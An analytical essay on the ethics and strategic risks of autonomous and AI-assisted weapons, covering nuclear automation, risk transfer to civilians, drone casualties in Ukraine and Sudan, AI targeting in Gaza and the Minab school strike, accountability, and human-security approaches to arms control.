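Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy policy, argued in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that armed forces have reasons of their own to avoid weapons they can't control. A commander wouldn't want a drone that might attack his own ships or start a battle he didn't choose. A Soviet decision offers some support for this. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but rejected it in favour of one that left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

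But militaries may be least cautious about automating nuclear forces, where caution matters most. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green warned that the states most likely to automate their nuclear forces are those that fear losing them in a first strike. Experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne discusses, suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if a machine will carry it out, because people have less power to change their minds. That may also tempt states to automate.

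Drones can also make a crisis easier to de-escalate. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes in response, then called them off, saying they would have killed about 150 people, which was disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players who lost a drone also retaliated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft. In the invented crisis at sea, the two governments might have treated the sunken boats as an expensive accident if the command ship had been out of range.

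However, a government that doesn't mind losing drones may send them to places where it would never send a pilot. Iran might also have hesitated to shoot down a crewed aircraft. In RAND's wargame, too, crewed systems appeared to deter better than uncrewed ones. Drones may therefore cause more small clashes, each less likely to escalate, and it's hard to say whether the total danger rises or falls.

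Autonomy could also make nuclear-armed governments less nervous. Geist and Lohn discuss Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed torpedo now called Poseidon. President Putin announced a successful test of it in October 2025. The torpedo would evade defences without human guidance and cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would take nearly three days to reach New York from the Arctic, so it is useless for a surprise attack and makes sense mainly as retaliation. A government that is sure it can retaliate has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. However, radio waves travel badly under water, so it may be impossible to recall the torpedo if the two sides agree on the second day to stop.

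Michael Mazarr and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt in *Disrupting Deterrence* (2022), a RAND study for the US Air Force. They found that a single technology usually helps deterrence fail but is not the main cause. They saw the greatest risk in several technologies together aggravating older problems, such as fear and misjudgment. They thought this might well happen over the following two decades, but also warned that American deterrence would suffer if the country fell behind.

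### Promises to keep people in control

In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted seven nuclear-armed states that had said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two nuclear-armed states, Israel and North Korea, were not among those counted.

Governments' promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in strength. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers more than the final order. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, the annual American defence law included a similar statement of policy.

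None of these promises is a treaty, and nobody verifies that the states keep them. A later president isn't legally bound by what Biden agreed with Xi, although the statement in the defence law stands until Congress changes it. The narrower promises also allow York's "pre-programmed president", because a government could keep them fully with very little human judgment behind a launch. Still, the promises are worth having because they rule out the most dangerous arrangement, in which software launches nuclear weapons by itself.

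### Regional war, nuclear war and extinction

Automated forces may well help start or widen a regional war within the next few decades. Several rival militaries already operate drones near each other, more of these weapons will probably be allowed to fire without human approval, and a few ordinary mistakes would be enough to cause a clash. Governments would still have to choose to keep fighting, and they have often chosen not to. But even if any one crisis is unlikely to escalate, there may be many crises, which would raise the overall risk.

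Nuclear war is also possible by these routes, but much more would have to go wrong. A drone battle would have to threaten something a nuclear power considers vital, or a false alarm would have to get past other sensors and several people. Nobody has the data to estimate the probability reliably. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities could ruin harvests around the world, and that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Other scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so these may be overestimates.

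The argument that such a catastrophe would cause human extinction is weak. Many people survive even in the worst of Xia's scenarios, and countries such as New Zealand and Australia would have a fair chance of feeding themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks humanity neglects such dangers, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at about 1 in 1,000, a figure that includes the chance of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Drones alone could not kill everyone, because they depend on factories, explosives and people to launch them, and all three would run out long before the drones had searched every village.

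## Who bears the risk and who answers for the harm

Most of the people whom automated weapons endanger have no part in deciding whether to build or use them.

| Group | What it may gain | What it risks | Its say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading state's soldiers | Distance from the enemy | Badly tested equipment, a wider war | A vote, but they must obey orders |
| Enemy soldiers | Very little | Death, with less chance to surrender | None, especially for conscripts |
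| Civilians in the war zone | Protection, if the weapons defend them | Death, injury, loss of power and food | None over the attacker |
| People where states test or resell the weapons | Sometimes arms for their own defence | Early faults, weapons in the hands of militias | Little |
| Bystander states | Protection, if the leader is an ally | Stray drones, refugees, shortages | Diplomacy |
| Citizens of the leading state | Safety from attack | Reprisals, the same tools in police hands | Votes and courts |
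| Later generations | Any lasting peace | A catastrophic war, arsenals they didn't choose | None |

The risks that weapons testing and resale pose to civilians are easy to overlook. In July 2025 a Ukrainian government agency invited foreign arms companies to test new weapons at the front. Ukraine's government had good reason to make that offer, but nobody asked the villagers nearby. People had even less choice in Sudan, where the army has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, since April 2023. Britain's Africa minister, Jenny Chapman, said that both sides were attacking civilians and aid workers with drones "supplied by their backers", according to NDTV's *Over 1,000 Civilians Died In Sudan Drone Strikes* (2026).

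Sudan is also at risk from wars it is not fighting. allAfrica's *Sudan: Armed Drones Leading Cause of Civilian Death* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that the Gulf crisis would probably delay fertiliser supplies and so add to the risk of famine in Sudan.

Citizens of a leading state have the most influence. In 2016, Dallas police used a remote-controlled robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman. When San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let city police use robots to kill, protests made them reverse the decision within about a week. A trader in a Sudanese market can't put that kind of pressure on the people who attack the market.

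### Risk transfer

The idea of *risk transfer*, lowering the danger to one group by raising it for another, comes from the British sociologist Martin Shaw. In *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (2004), Shaw argued that Western governments had adopted a new way of fighting because they had known since Vietnam that the deaths of their own soldiers could turn voters against a war. They bombed from a safe height and left as much of the ground fighting as they could to local allies.

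Shaw thought this was in one way an improvement on the bombing of cities in the Second World War, since precise weapons killed more enemy soldiers than civilians. But bombing from a distance also leads to mistakes. Because planners knew this, Shaw considered the repeated "small massacres" of civilians a predictable result of keeping pilots safe. Governments then tried to limit news coverage of the massacres. They worried less about deaths that were harder to trace to them, such as those from a ruined water supply.

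Shaw collected these estimates from several studies:

| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Enemy troops killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | Thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 |

These numbers show that the risk was unequal, but not quite that NATO moved it from its pilots to civilians in Kosovo. To show that, one would have to know how many civilians would have died if NATO had fought differently. Flying lower might have spared some of them. In April 1999 NATO aircraft bombed a convoy of refugees, killing about 70, after pilots mistook it for a military one. But a ground invasion might well have killed more than 500 civilians. Shaw's claim is convincing about high-altitude bombing but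 less certain about whole wars.

Remotely piloted drones complicate his account because the pilot's safety no longer depends on the aircraft's height. A drone can fly low and watch a house for hours before anyone decides to fire, so it could protect both pilots and civilians. Autonomy is more likely to transfer risk from pilots to civilians. If an army lets drones attack without approval so that fewer pilots have to work near the front, it protects the pilots by removing a check that might have saved a civilian.

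People have long disagreed about how much danger soldiers should accept to protect civilians. The philosopher Michael Walzer wrote that civilians have a right to "due care" and that soldiers must sometimes risk their lives to save them, but only up to a limit. Shaw replied that Western forces had come nowhere near that limit. In the first three months of the Afghan campaign, enemy action killed one American, a CIA officer, while American bombing killed at least 1,000 civilians. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that soldiers should avoid imposing a risk on civilians even if that means accepting a somewhat greater risk themselves.

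Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, took the opposite view in 2005, arguing that when a state fights terrorists in territory it doesn't control, its soldiers' safety comes before that of the civilians there. Walzer and Avishai Margalit answered in 2009 that soldiers should take the same care as they would if those civilians were their fellow citizens. This is a useful test for automated weapons. An army that would never let a drone choose targets over its own towns needs a good reason to allow it over someone else's.

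### The paradox of riskless war

Paul Kahn, a legal scholar at Yale, argues in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a soldier's right to kill enemy soldiers rests on self-defence, since each side's soldiers threaten the other's. It can't rest on the enemy soldiers' guilt, because many of them are conscripts who have done nothing to deserve death. If one side can kill without risk to itself, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves. They are more like police, who may use force only against people who are guilty of something or about to hurt someone. A state that protects all its soldiers from danger therefore loses the usual justification for killing the enemy's.

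The best answer to Kahn is that soldiers usually defend other people as well as themselves. A Ukrainian drone pilot may be in a cellar ten kilometres from the Russian soldiers she attacks, but they still threaten the Ukrainian infantry facing them and the towns behind the front line. It would be odd if she had to put herself in danger to gain the right to stop them. Strawser's case for uninhabited aircraft depends on the same idea, since he thinks a just cause makes the killing permissible and mutual danger adds nothing to the justification.

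Kahn's argument is stronger where enemy soldiers pose almost no threat. Shaw gives the example of Iraqi conscripts whom American forces buried in the sand with bulldozers at the end of the Gulf War. The laws of war allow attacks on sleeping or retreating soldiers, partly because those soldiers might fight tomorrow. A force with complete control of the air and machines that need no rest could often wait without much risk to see whether such soldiers surrender.

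### Whether cheap wars start more readily

Critics also fear that governments will go to war more often if few of their own soldiers will die. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) assume that autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. They still expect the weapons to do harm, because leaders who risk few of their own people will face less opposition to war at home. An enemy who can't reach the other side's soldiers may also turn to terrorism or attack civilians.

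Better weapons could make each war less deadly but still increase total deaths if governments fought more wars. If a weapon halved the number of civilians killed in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total civilian deaths would rise by 50 per cent.

The evidence that this will happen is limited. In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke writes that "little is known" about how new ways of fighting will affect the motives for using force. In survey experiments for *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans were more willing to support attacks by drones than by ground troops. But leaders consider more than voters' approval.

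American policy provides better evidence. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country with which it was not at war, and it probably would not have flown as many raids with crewed aircraft. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president can fight without congressional approval. One of its reasons was that American forces faced little danger.

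Drones can also prolong a war. The rainy season used to bring a lull in Sudan's ground fighting, but Türk said that drones now let the fighting continue through the rains.

This evidence suggests that low risk makes small attacks and long campaigns easier to start and harder to stop, which is a narrower claim than critics usually make. It is much less clear that low risk causes large wars. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with human soldiers and kept fighting after very heavy losses, so the prospect of casualties doesn't reliably restrain a government that can suppress criticism.

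### Civilians killed by drones

People often count remotely piloted, autonomous, and AI-assisted attacks together. In AI-assisted attacks, software proposes or ranks targets and people approve them. Attacks by many long-range drones fit none of these categories, because the drones fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch.

The United Nations counts civilian casualties by type of weapon, not by how automated the weapon was. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 in Ukraine between February 2022 and April 2025. In July 2026 they killed 111 and injured 710, which Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026) describes as the worst month of the war for such attacks. They killed 87 civilians in September, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives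 of 328 people in September* (2026), and 68 in October. Deaths in these three months total 266, about two-thirds as many as between February 2022 and April 2025.

Other weapons killed more people. In October 2026 missiles and long-range drones, which the UN counts together, accounted for 55 per cent of civilian casualties, according to Actualno's *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). Short-range drones accounted for 19 per cent and glide bombs for 18 per cent. The total is also rising, so drones have not simply replaced deadlier weapons. From January to October, attacks killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218, 63 per cent more casualties than in the same months of 2025. Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026) reports that the UN has confirmed nearly 18,000 civilian deaths in Ukraine since February 2022.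 Russian officials say that 250 civilians died in Russia in the first half of 2026, but the UN has mostly been unable to check this number.

Drone strikes are the main cause of civilian deaths in Sudan. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) reports that the UN confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths there between January and October 2026, over 1,630 of them from drone strikes, and that the true numbers are probably higher. In the first half of the year, the UN recorded at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities. Later, 29 strikes that the UN attributes to the Rapid Support Forces hit power and fuel sites in 11 states in just over two weeks. The blackouts interrupted surgery and dialysis for people far from the front, and any deaths they caused may not be included in the figures.

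Very little of this is evidence about autonomous weapons. Pilots steer most short-range drones, and the UN's reports on Sudan don't suggest that software is choosing the targets. The figures do show what cheap, plentiful drones can do to civilians, and how little it can help to have a person in control. *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) reports that people near the Ukrainian front told monitors they felt hunted while shopping or walking their dogs. If pilots are doing this deliberately, they can see whom they are attacking.

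### Software that proposes targets

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to help choose targets in Gaza. The system rated Palestinians by how likely they were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man. If those numbers are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

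The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to check each target independently. It has acknowledged using a different system, the Gospel, to help produce targets quickly. So software did help to propose targets in Gaza, but the claims about the error rate and the 20-second checks come only from the anonymous officers. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 deaths by the end of November 2025, and nobody outside the Israeli army can say how many followed a recommendation from software.

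On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war in Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died. Later reports give more than 150 deaths, including 123 children.

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, but a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. An American analyst seems to have noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The database still listed the site as military when planners used the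 Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps rank targets, to prepare more than 1,000 strikes for the first 24 hours.

Early accounts cleared the software. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials who blamed the people who kept the target lists. He adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since a web search would have found the school. But Bloomberg later described an internal Pentagon investigation which, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. It also found that planners had little time and that the Pentagon had cut the number of people working on civilian protection. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that nothing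 shows its software was at fault.

These accounts are compatible. People made the original mistake, and no public evidence shows that AI chose the school. But the software let planners prepare targets faster than anyone could check them properly, and its users believed it had made a check that it had not. According to Military Times, Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would not have prevented this, because people approved the strikes.

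### Imposing risk without consent

Nobody can ask every person near a battlefield for permission to put them at risk, and if consent were always necessary, even Ukraine could not rightly defend itself. People also impose small risks on strangers in peacetime, by driving for example. It is hard to say when imposing risk without consent is fair, and three common moral tests can give different answers.

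Suppose an army has to clear a few enemy fighters from a village of 5,000 people. It can send 20 soldiers or a group of autonomous drones.

| | Soldiers | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among soldiers | 2 | 0 |
| Expected deaths among villagers | 1 | 2.5 |
| Risk to each soldier | 10% | 0% |
| Risk to each villager | 0.02% | 0.05% |

If only the total harm matters, the army should send the drones, since 2.5 deaths are better than three. This test has the advantage of counting everyone equally. It also explains why a weapon's wider effects matter, because a choice that saves half a life in one village could lead to many more deaths if it makes the next war more likely.

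A test based on rights would probably favour putting the risk on the soldiers. The villagers have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, and it is generally worse to kill someone than to fail to protect someone else. Soldiers have usually accepted some danger as part of the job, though this is less true of conscripts. Most people who believe in rights would still allow exceptions if the alternative were bad enough.

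In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed asking instead whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. This test compares people one at a time instead of adding up their losses. Each soldier would avoid a 10 per cent chance of death, while each villager would face an extra 0.03 per cent chance, so the soldier seems to have the stronger complaint. But a villager could reply that someone in the village will probably die, and that this person's complaint is as serious as a soldier's.

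The villagers might reasonably accept some of the danger if the army is freeing them from an occupier, because they share in the benefit. If the army is pursuing its own country's enemies, the villagers get nothing in return.

It seems permissible to impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it if either they share in the benefit or the danger to others is grave, provided that no safer method would do and the attacker would accept the same rule for its own people. A country under invasion can often meet these conditions, but it is harder for a country that is already safe and wants to be a little safer. Some philosophers compare this to crime, which people put up with to some extent because ending it would take intolerable measures. Similarly, a state can't claim a right to reduce its own risk to almost nothing by raising everyone else's. Matching a dangerous rival may meet the conditions,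 but a lasting lead over every rival usually would not, unless it also made the people it endangered safer.

### Whether anyone can answer for the harm

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would cause some deaths for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. He assumed that a just war requires someone to answer for the people it kills, and imagined an advanced machine that attacks soldiers who have surrendered. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who couldn't predict the attack and may have warned that the machine could make bad choices, or the commander, who ordered the machine's use but didn't control what it attacked. Nobody could meaningfully punish the machine, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

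He was thinking of machines that learn and decide for themselves, which are much more independent than a drone that looks for tanks. With simpler weapons, it is reasonable to blame the commander, because he chose the place, the time and the type of target. If he sends a drone down a road full of refugees to attack any truck it finds, he is still to blame, even though the software picked the particular truck.

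Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller gave a more general reply in their 2015 paper. Engineers build bridges to an agreed safety standard, and if a bridge that meets the standard falls in a freak storm, nobody is to blame. They thought governments could set similar standards for autonomous weapons. Someone would be responsible if a weapon fell short of the standard, and any mistakes made by weapons that met it would be accidents.

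This is a good answer in principle, but the people who use a bridge also benefit from it, and their own government sets the standard. With an automated weapon, the attacker's government would set the standard and foreigners would be killed. Investigators would also need good records of what the weapon detected and why it fired. Without them, it would be very hard to tell an unavoidable accident from a negligent decision. In September 2026, states at the UN talks removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability from their final text. Human Rights Watch reported that Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on changes that weakened the text.

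The law also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the harm. A war crime normally requires intent or knowledge, and a commander who had good reason to trust a weapon may have had neither. The commander's state could still owe compensation, but states seldom pay it willingly.

Minab suggests that Sparrow's problem can arise without an autonomous weapon. An analyst recorded a change in the wrong place, others failed to update a database, staff trusted their software, and political leaders wanted a huge attack on the first day. Each could blame somebody else. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but its report isn't binding, and the Pentagon had not released its own investigation when Bloomberg described it. The system already lets people avoid answering for harm, and autonomy would add a machine that can't be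 questioned.

### The argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, called in 2013 for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. He thought that even if they could be used lawfully, using them would treat people as objects, because no human being would have considered whether a particular person should die. The victim would also have nobody to appeal to for mercy. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, had made a similar argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared a decision to kill with a trial, which requires someone who understands what a human life is worth, even if a computer's verdicts would be accurate.

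The usual reply is that ordinary war isn't dignified either. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference doesn't consider his victims as individuals, and landmines have for well over a century killed people without anyone making a decision at the moment of death. The drone pilots who hunt civilians around Kherson do see their victims, but it is hard to believe this makes the deaths more dignified.

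Heyns and Asaro could say that a person might show mercy, and that existing cruelty is no excuse for adding more. Both points are true, but the argument then depends on how often people do show mercy, which is an empirical question. We also have to weigh it against people's interest in staying alive. A villager would probably choose a 1 per cent chance of dying by a machine's decision over a 2 per cent chance of dying by a soldier's.

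The argument from dignity is therefore a reason to be especially wary of weapons that target people, and of armies that take away a decision a person could have made in order to save a few seconds. It gives no reason to object to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. It would also be much weaker against a weapon that clearly saved civilian lives, if anyone ever builds one.

### What the public thinks

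Polls usually find that most people oppose autonomous weapons. In a 2018 Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of respondents across 26 countries were opposed. A survey of 28 countries about two years later found 62 per cent opposed and 21 per cent in favour. The most common objection was that machines should not be allowed to kill. The campaign had an interest in the result, and people who answer online surveys in poorer countries are often richer and better educated than most people there.

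In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how firmly Americans opposed autonomous weapons by giving different groups different information before asking for their views. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also much more willing to use them to protect American troops. The public's dislike may be sincere, but it could weaken quickly in a race, since voters in each country would be more likely to support a programme if the rival country had one.

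In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka used an experiment with a large sample of Americans to examine why people oppose autonomous weapons. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people thought the weapons would make more mistakes than humans. They found limited evidence that concern for dignity mattered, and responsibility seemed to matter less. The philosophers' two main objections are therefore not what moves most Americans, though the objections could still be right.

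Public opinion can't settle the ethics. Horowitz surveyed Americans, most of whom would be at relatively little risk from these weapons. Nobody has a comparable survey of people in Sudan's Kordofan region, where more than two-thirds of the documented civilian casualties in the first half of 2026 occurred.

### Restraint shifts risk too

Defenders of automated weapons have a good reply to much of this. If Ukraine gave up guided drones, some of the danger would move to the infantry who would have to hold the line without them, including conscripts who never volunteered. If the line broke, more of it would move to civilians under Russian occupation. Those civilians can't consent to a policy of restraint, just as villagers can't consent to a drone.

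The reply works best against unilateral restraint. It is weaker when both sides would give something up, because Ukraine's conscripts are also targets for Russian drones. In October 2026, six civilians were killed and 105 injured in the Kherson region, fewer than in previous months. Actualno reports that this may have been partly due to a temporary local ceasefire near the town of Oleshky. One month in one region is slight evidence, but the danger may have fallen for people on both banks of the river.

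## What it would mean to put human security first

Human security covers people in general, not only a government's own citizens. A government that put it first would therefore have to count greater safety for people on the enemy's side as a gain, which defence ministries don't usually do. This would change which weapons the government had reason to buy and how much it was willing to spend on them.

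### Where the idea came from

Mahbub ul Haq, a former finance minister of Pakistan, was advising the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) when he and a team of scholars produced its *Human Development Report 1994*. They complained that the "potential for conflict between states" had shaped ideas of security for too long (quoted in E-International Relations' *Human Security at Twenty*). They divided human security into seven areas: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political. On this view, people can be very insecure even if no one is threatening to invade their country. Personal security includes safety from war, but also from crime and violence at home. Community security protects groups such as ethnic minorities, and political security is mostly freedom from repression.

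A commission led by Sadako Ogata, who had run the UN's refugee agency, and the economist Amartya Sen tried to make the idea more precise in *Human Security Now* (2003). They defined human security as protecting "the vital core of all human lives", meaning what people need to survive, earn a living and keep their dignity. They didn't list everything in this core, because people in different places value different things. They wrote that human security complements state security rather than replacing it.

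Canada and Norway had already adopted a narrower version. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister from 1996 to 2000, concentrated on protecting people from violence, and his main success was the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, which Norway also promoted. Mines were useful to armies, but campaigners argued that the harm outweighed this because mines kept killing farmers and children for decades after the soldiers had left. By May 1999, Canada, Norway and ten other countries, including Jordan, Mali and Thailand, had formed a Human Security Network, according to *Human Security Defining the Elephant and Imagining Its Tasks*. None of the major military powers belonged to it.

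In *The Insecurity of Human Security*, the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai (2014) describes two ways that human security changes older thinking. It protects individuals instead of the state, and it counts dangers such as hunger and natural disasters as well as armed attack. One can accept the first change without the second, and the first matters more for judging weapons.

### Garcia's proposal

Denise Garcia, a political scientist at Northeastern University, applied this way of thinking to automated weapons in *The AI Military Race* (2023). According to the university, the book introduces three ideas: common good governance, transnational networked cooperation and humanity's security. Garcia had proposed a fourth, preventive security governance, several years earlier. The last column of the table shows what each idea seems to require in practice.

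| Idea | Meaning | What a state would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Common good governance | Governments and others create things that benefit everyone, such as shared rules on military AI | Accept the limits it wants others to accept |
| Transnational networked cooperation | Officials, scientists and campaigners work on a problem across borders | Let independent experts check its claims, and let campaigners into the talks |
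| Humanity's security | The aim is the safety and dignity of all people, including later generations | Count foreigners and people not yet born when it assesses a weapon |
| Preventive security governance | States write rules for a new weapon before it spreads | Agree to limits before anyone has proved the harm |

Allison Pytlak's *Book Review* in Global Policy lists Garcia's five conditions for networked cooperation: authoritative knowledge, precautionary rules, communities of experts, cross-border campaign networks, and cooperation that promotes urgency. Pytlak recommends the book but finds it repetitive in places, and warns that readers who want a wider study of military AI may find its focus on autonomous weapons limiting. She is a sympathetic reader, having helped to run the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

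Garcia is mainly concerned about letting software decide whom to attack, and her central proposal is a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons. She doesn't object to all military uses of AI. She has drawn on earlier agreements about the ozone layer, Antarctica, the oceans, outer space, and nuclear and chemical weapons. The ozone layer and Antarctica are encouraging examples but fairly easy ones, because no government expected to lose a war by giving up ozone-depleting gases or keeping its army out of Antarctica.

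The idea of writing rules early comes from *Future arms, technologies, and international law* (Garcia, 2016), which proposed turning existing legal principles into specific rules wherever the law on a new technology is missing or imprecise. A weapon is easier to limit when no army depends on it and no company makes money from it. But at that stage it is also harder to know what to limit, since a rule may ban something harmless or miss the version that armies end up using. States have partly lost the chance to act first on autonomous weapons, since some armies already own the Harpy. They could still act early on cheap drones that hunt people.

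Garcia's argument assumes that every state gains when states control or prohibit a weapon. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, this is true if the alternative is a race. But a government that expects to lead alone may hope to gain more from its lead than from an agreement. Such a government will accept her argument only if it gives up that hope or starts to care about how its lead affects other people.

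She is more convincing when she criticizes the aim of leading in military AI. In Northeastern Global News' *Military AI*, she argues that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had "resurrected" the thinking behind the Cold War nuclear build-up. She wants the United States to keep pushing for smaller nuclear arsenals and to develop standards that keep people in control of decisions in war. This is sensible advice for a well-defended country, but it is less help to a small country with a hostile army on its border, which might be conquered before a treaty took effect.

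### One purchase, judged in two ways

Suppose Northland, one of the two invented countries in the crisis at sea, wants to spend $500 million on 10,000 autonomous attack drones that can reach Southland's air bases and cities. It could instead spend the money on interceptors that only shoot down drones near its own territory. The numbers below are invented too.

| | No purchase | Purchase, no response | Purchase, Southland buys as many | Interceptors instead |
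|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drones (Northland / Southland) | 8,000 / 10,000 | 18,000 / 10,000 | 18,000 / 20,000 | 8,000 / 10,000 |
| Chance of war in ten years | 10% | 6% | 10% | 7% |
| Northlanders killed if war comes | 18,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 13,000 |
| Southlanders killed if war comes | 14,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Expected deaths | 3,200 | 2,400 | 5,000 | 1,960 |

A Northland official who looks only at the balance of attack drones will approve the purchase whatever Southland does. Northland starts with eight drones for every ten of Southland's. If Southland doesn't respond, Northland ends up with 18 for every ten, and if Southland buys as many, Northland still rises to nine for every ten.

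Comparing expected deaths leads to a different answer. If *p* is the probability that Southland responds, the purchase leads to 2,400 + 2,600*p* expected deaths. This is lower than 3,200, the figure for doing nothing, only if *p* is below about 31 per cent. If Southland responds, the balance is slightly better for Northland than before, but expected deaths rise by 1,800.

The answer also depends on whose deaths count. If Northland counts only its own people, doing nothing leads to 1,800 expected deaths and buying the drones leads to 720 + 1,280*p*, where *p* is the probability that Southland responds. The purchase is worthwhile unless that probability is above about 84 per cent. Between 31 and 84 per cent, a government should prefer the drones to doing nothing only if it cares about its own citizens alone. The interceptors lead to the fewest expected deaths in total, although they add nothing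 to Northland's count of attack drones.

With other numbers, the purchase could be the better choice, and no real ministry knows the chance of war in the next ten years. But a minister who claims that the drones will deter an attack is already guessing at that chance. Writing the guess down makes it easier for others to challenge.

The calculation leaves out some later victims. The United Nations' *The Security We Need* (2025) recounts that small arms and light weapons from Libya reached insurgents and terrorist groups across the Sahel after 2011. If Northland's government fell, its drones could reach similar groups.

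A more serious fault of simply counting deaths is that it can favour surrender. If Southland invades, the quickest way to save lives may be for Northland to give up on the first day. But the people of an occupied country can face torture, deportation and the loss of every political right. UNDP's seven areas are useful here because someone living in terror of the secret police isn't secure. Many people would also give less weight to the deaths of invading soldiers, especially if they volunteered. Neither correction justifies ignoring Southland's civilians.

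### What the money could buy instead

Governments spent $2.887 trillion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). That is $352 for every person in the world, or 2.5 per cent of everything the world produced. Spending has risen for 11 years in a row. If present trends continue, it could reach $4.7 trillion to $6.6 trillion a year by 2035, according to *The true cost of peace*, published by the United Nations.

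In his 2025 report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres compared these sums with the cost of meeting human needs. Ending hunger by 2030 would cost about $93 billion a year, or 3 per cent of what governments spent on their armed forces in 2025. Military spending rose by $229 billion in 2024, more than enough to cover that year's shortfall in education in poorer countries ($97 billion) and the lowest estimate for basic health care ($100 billion). But the yearly shortfall for all the UN's development goals is about $4 trillion, and abolishing every country's armed forces would save less than three-quarters of that.

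Guterres also argues that military spending crowds out social spending. In low- and middle-income countries, a 1 per cent rise in military spending goes with a fall of nearly 1 per cent in publicly funded health care. In upper-middle-income countries the fall is about half as large. These are correlations, and a war could cause both changes by forcing a government to buy weapons while destroying its tax revenue. One of the report's charts is even weaker evidence, because it plots the military's share of public spending against the share for social needs, and shares of the same total tend to move in opposite directions.

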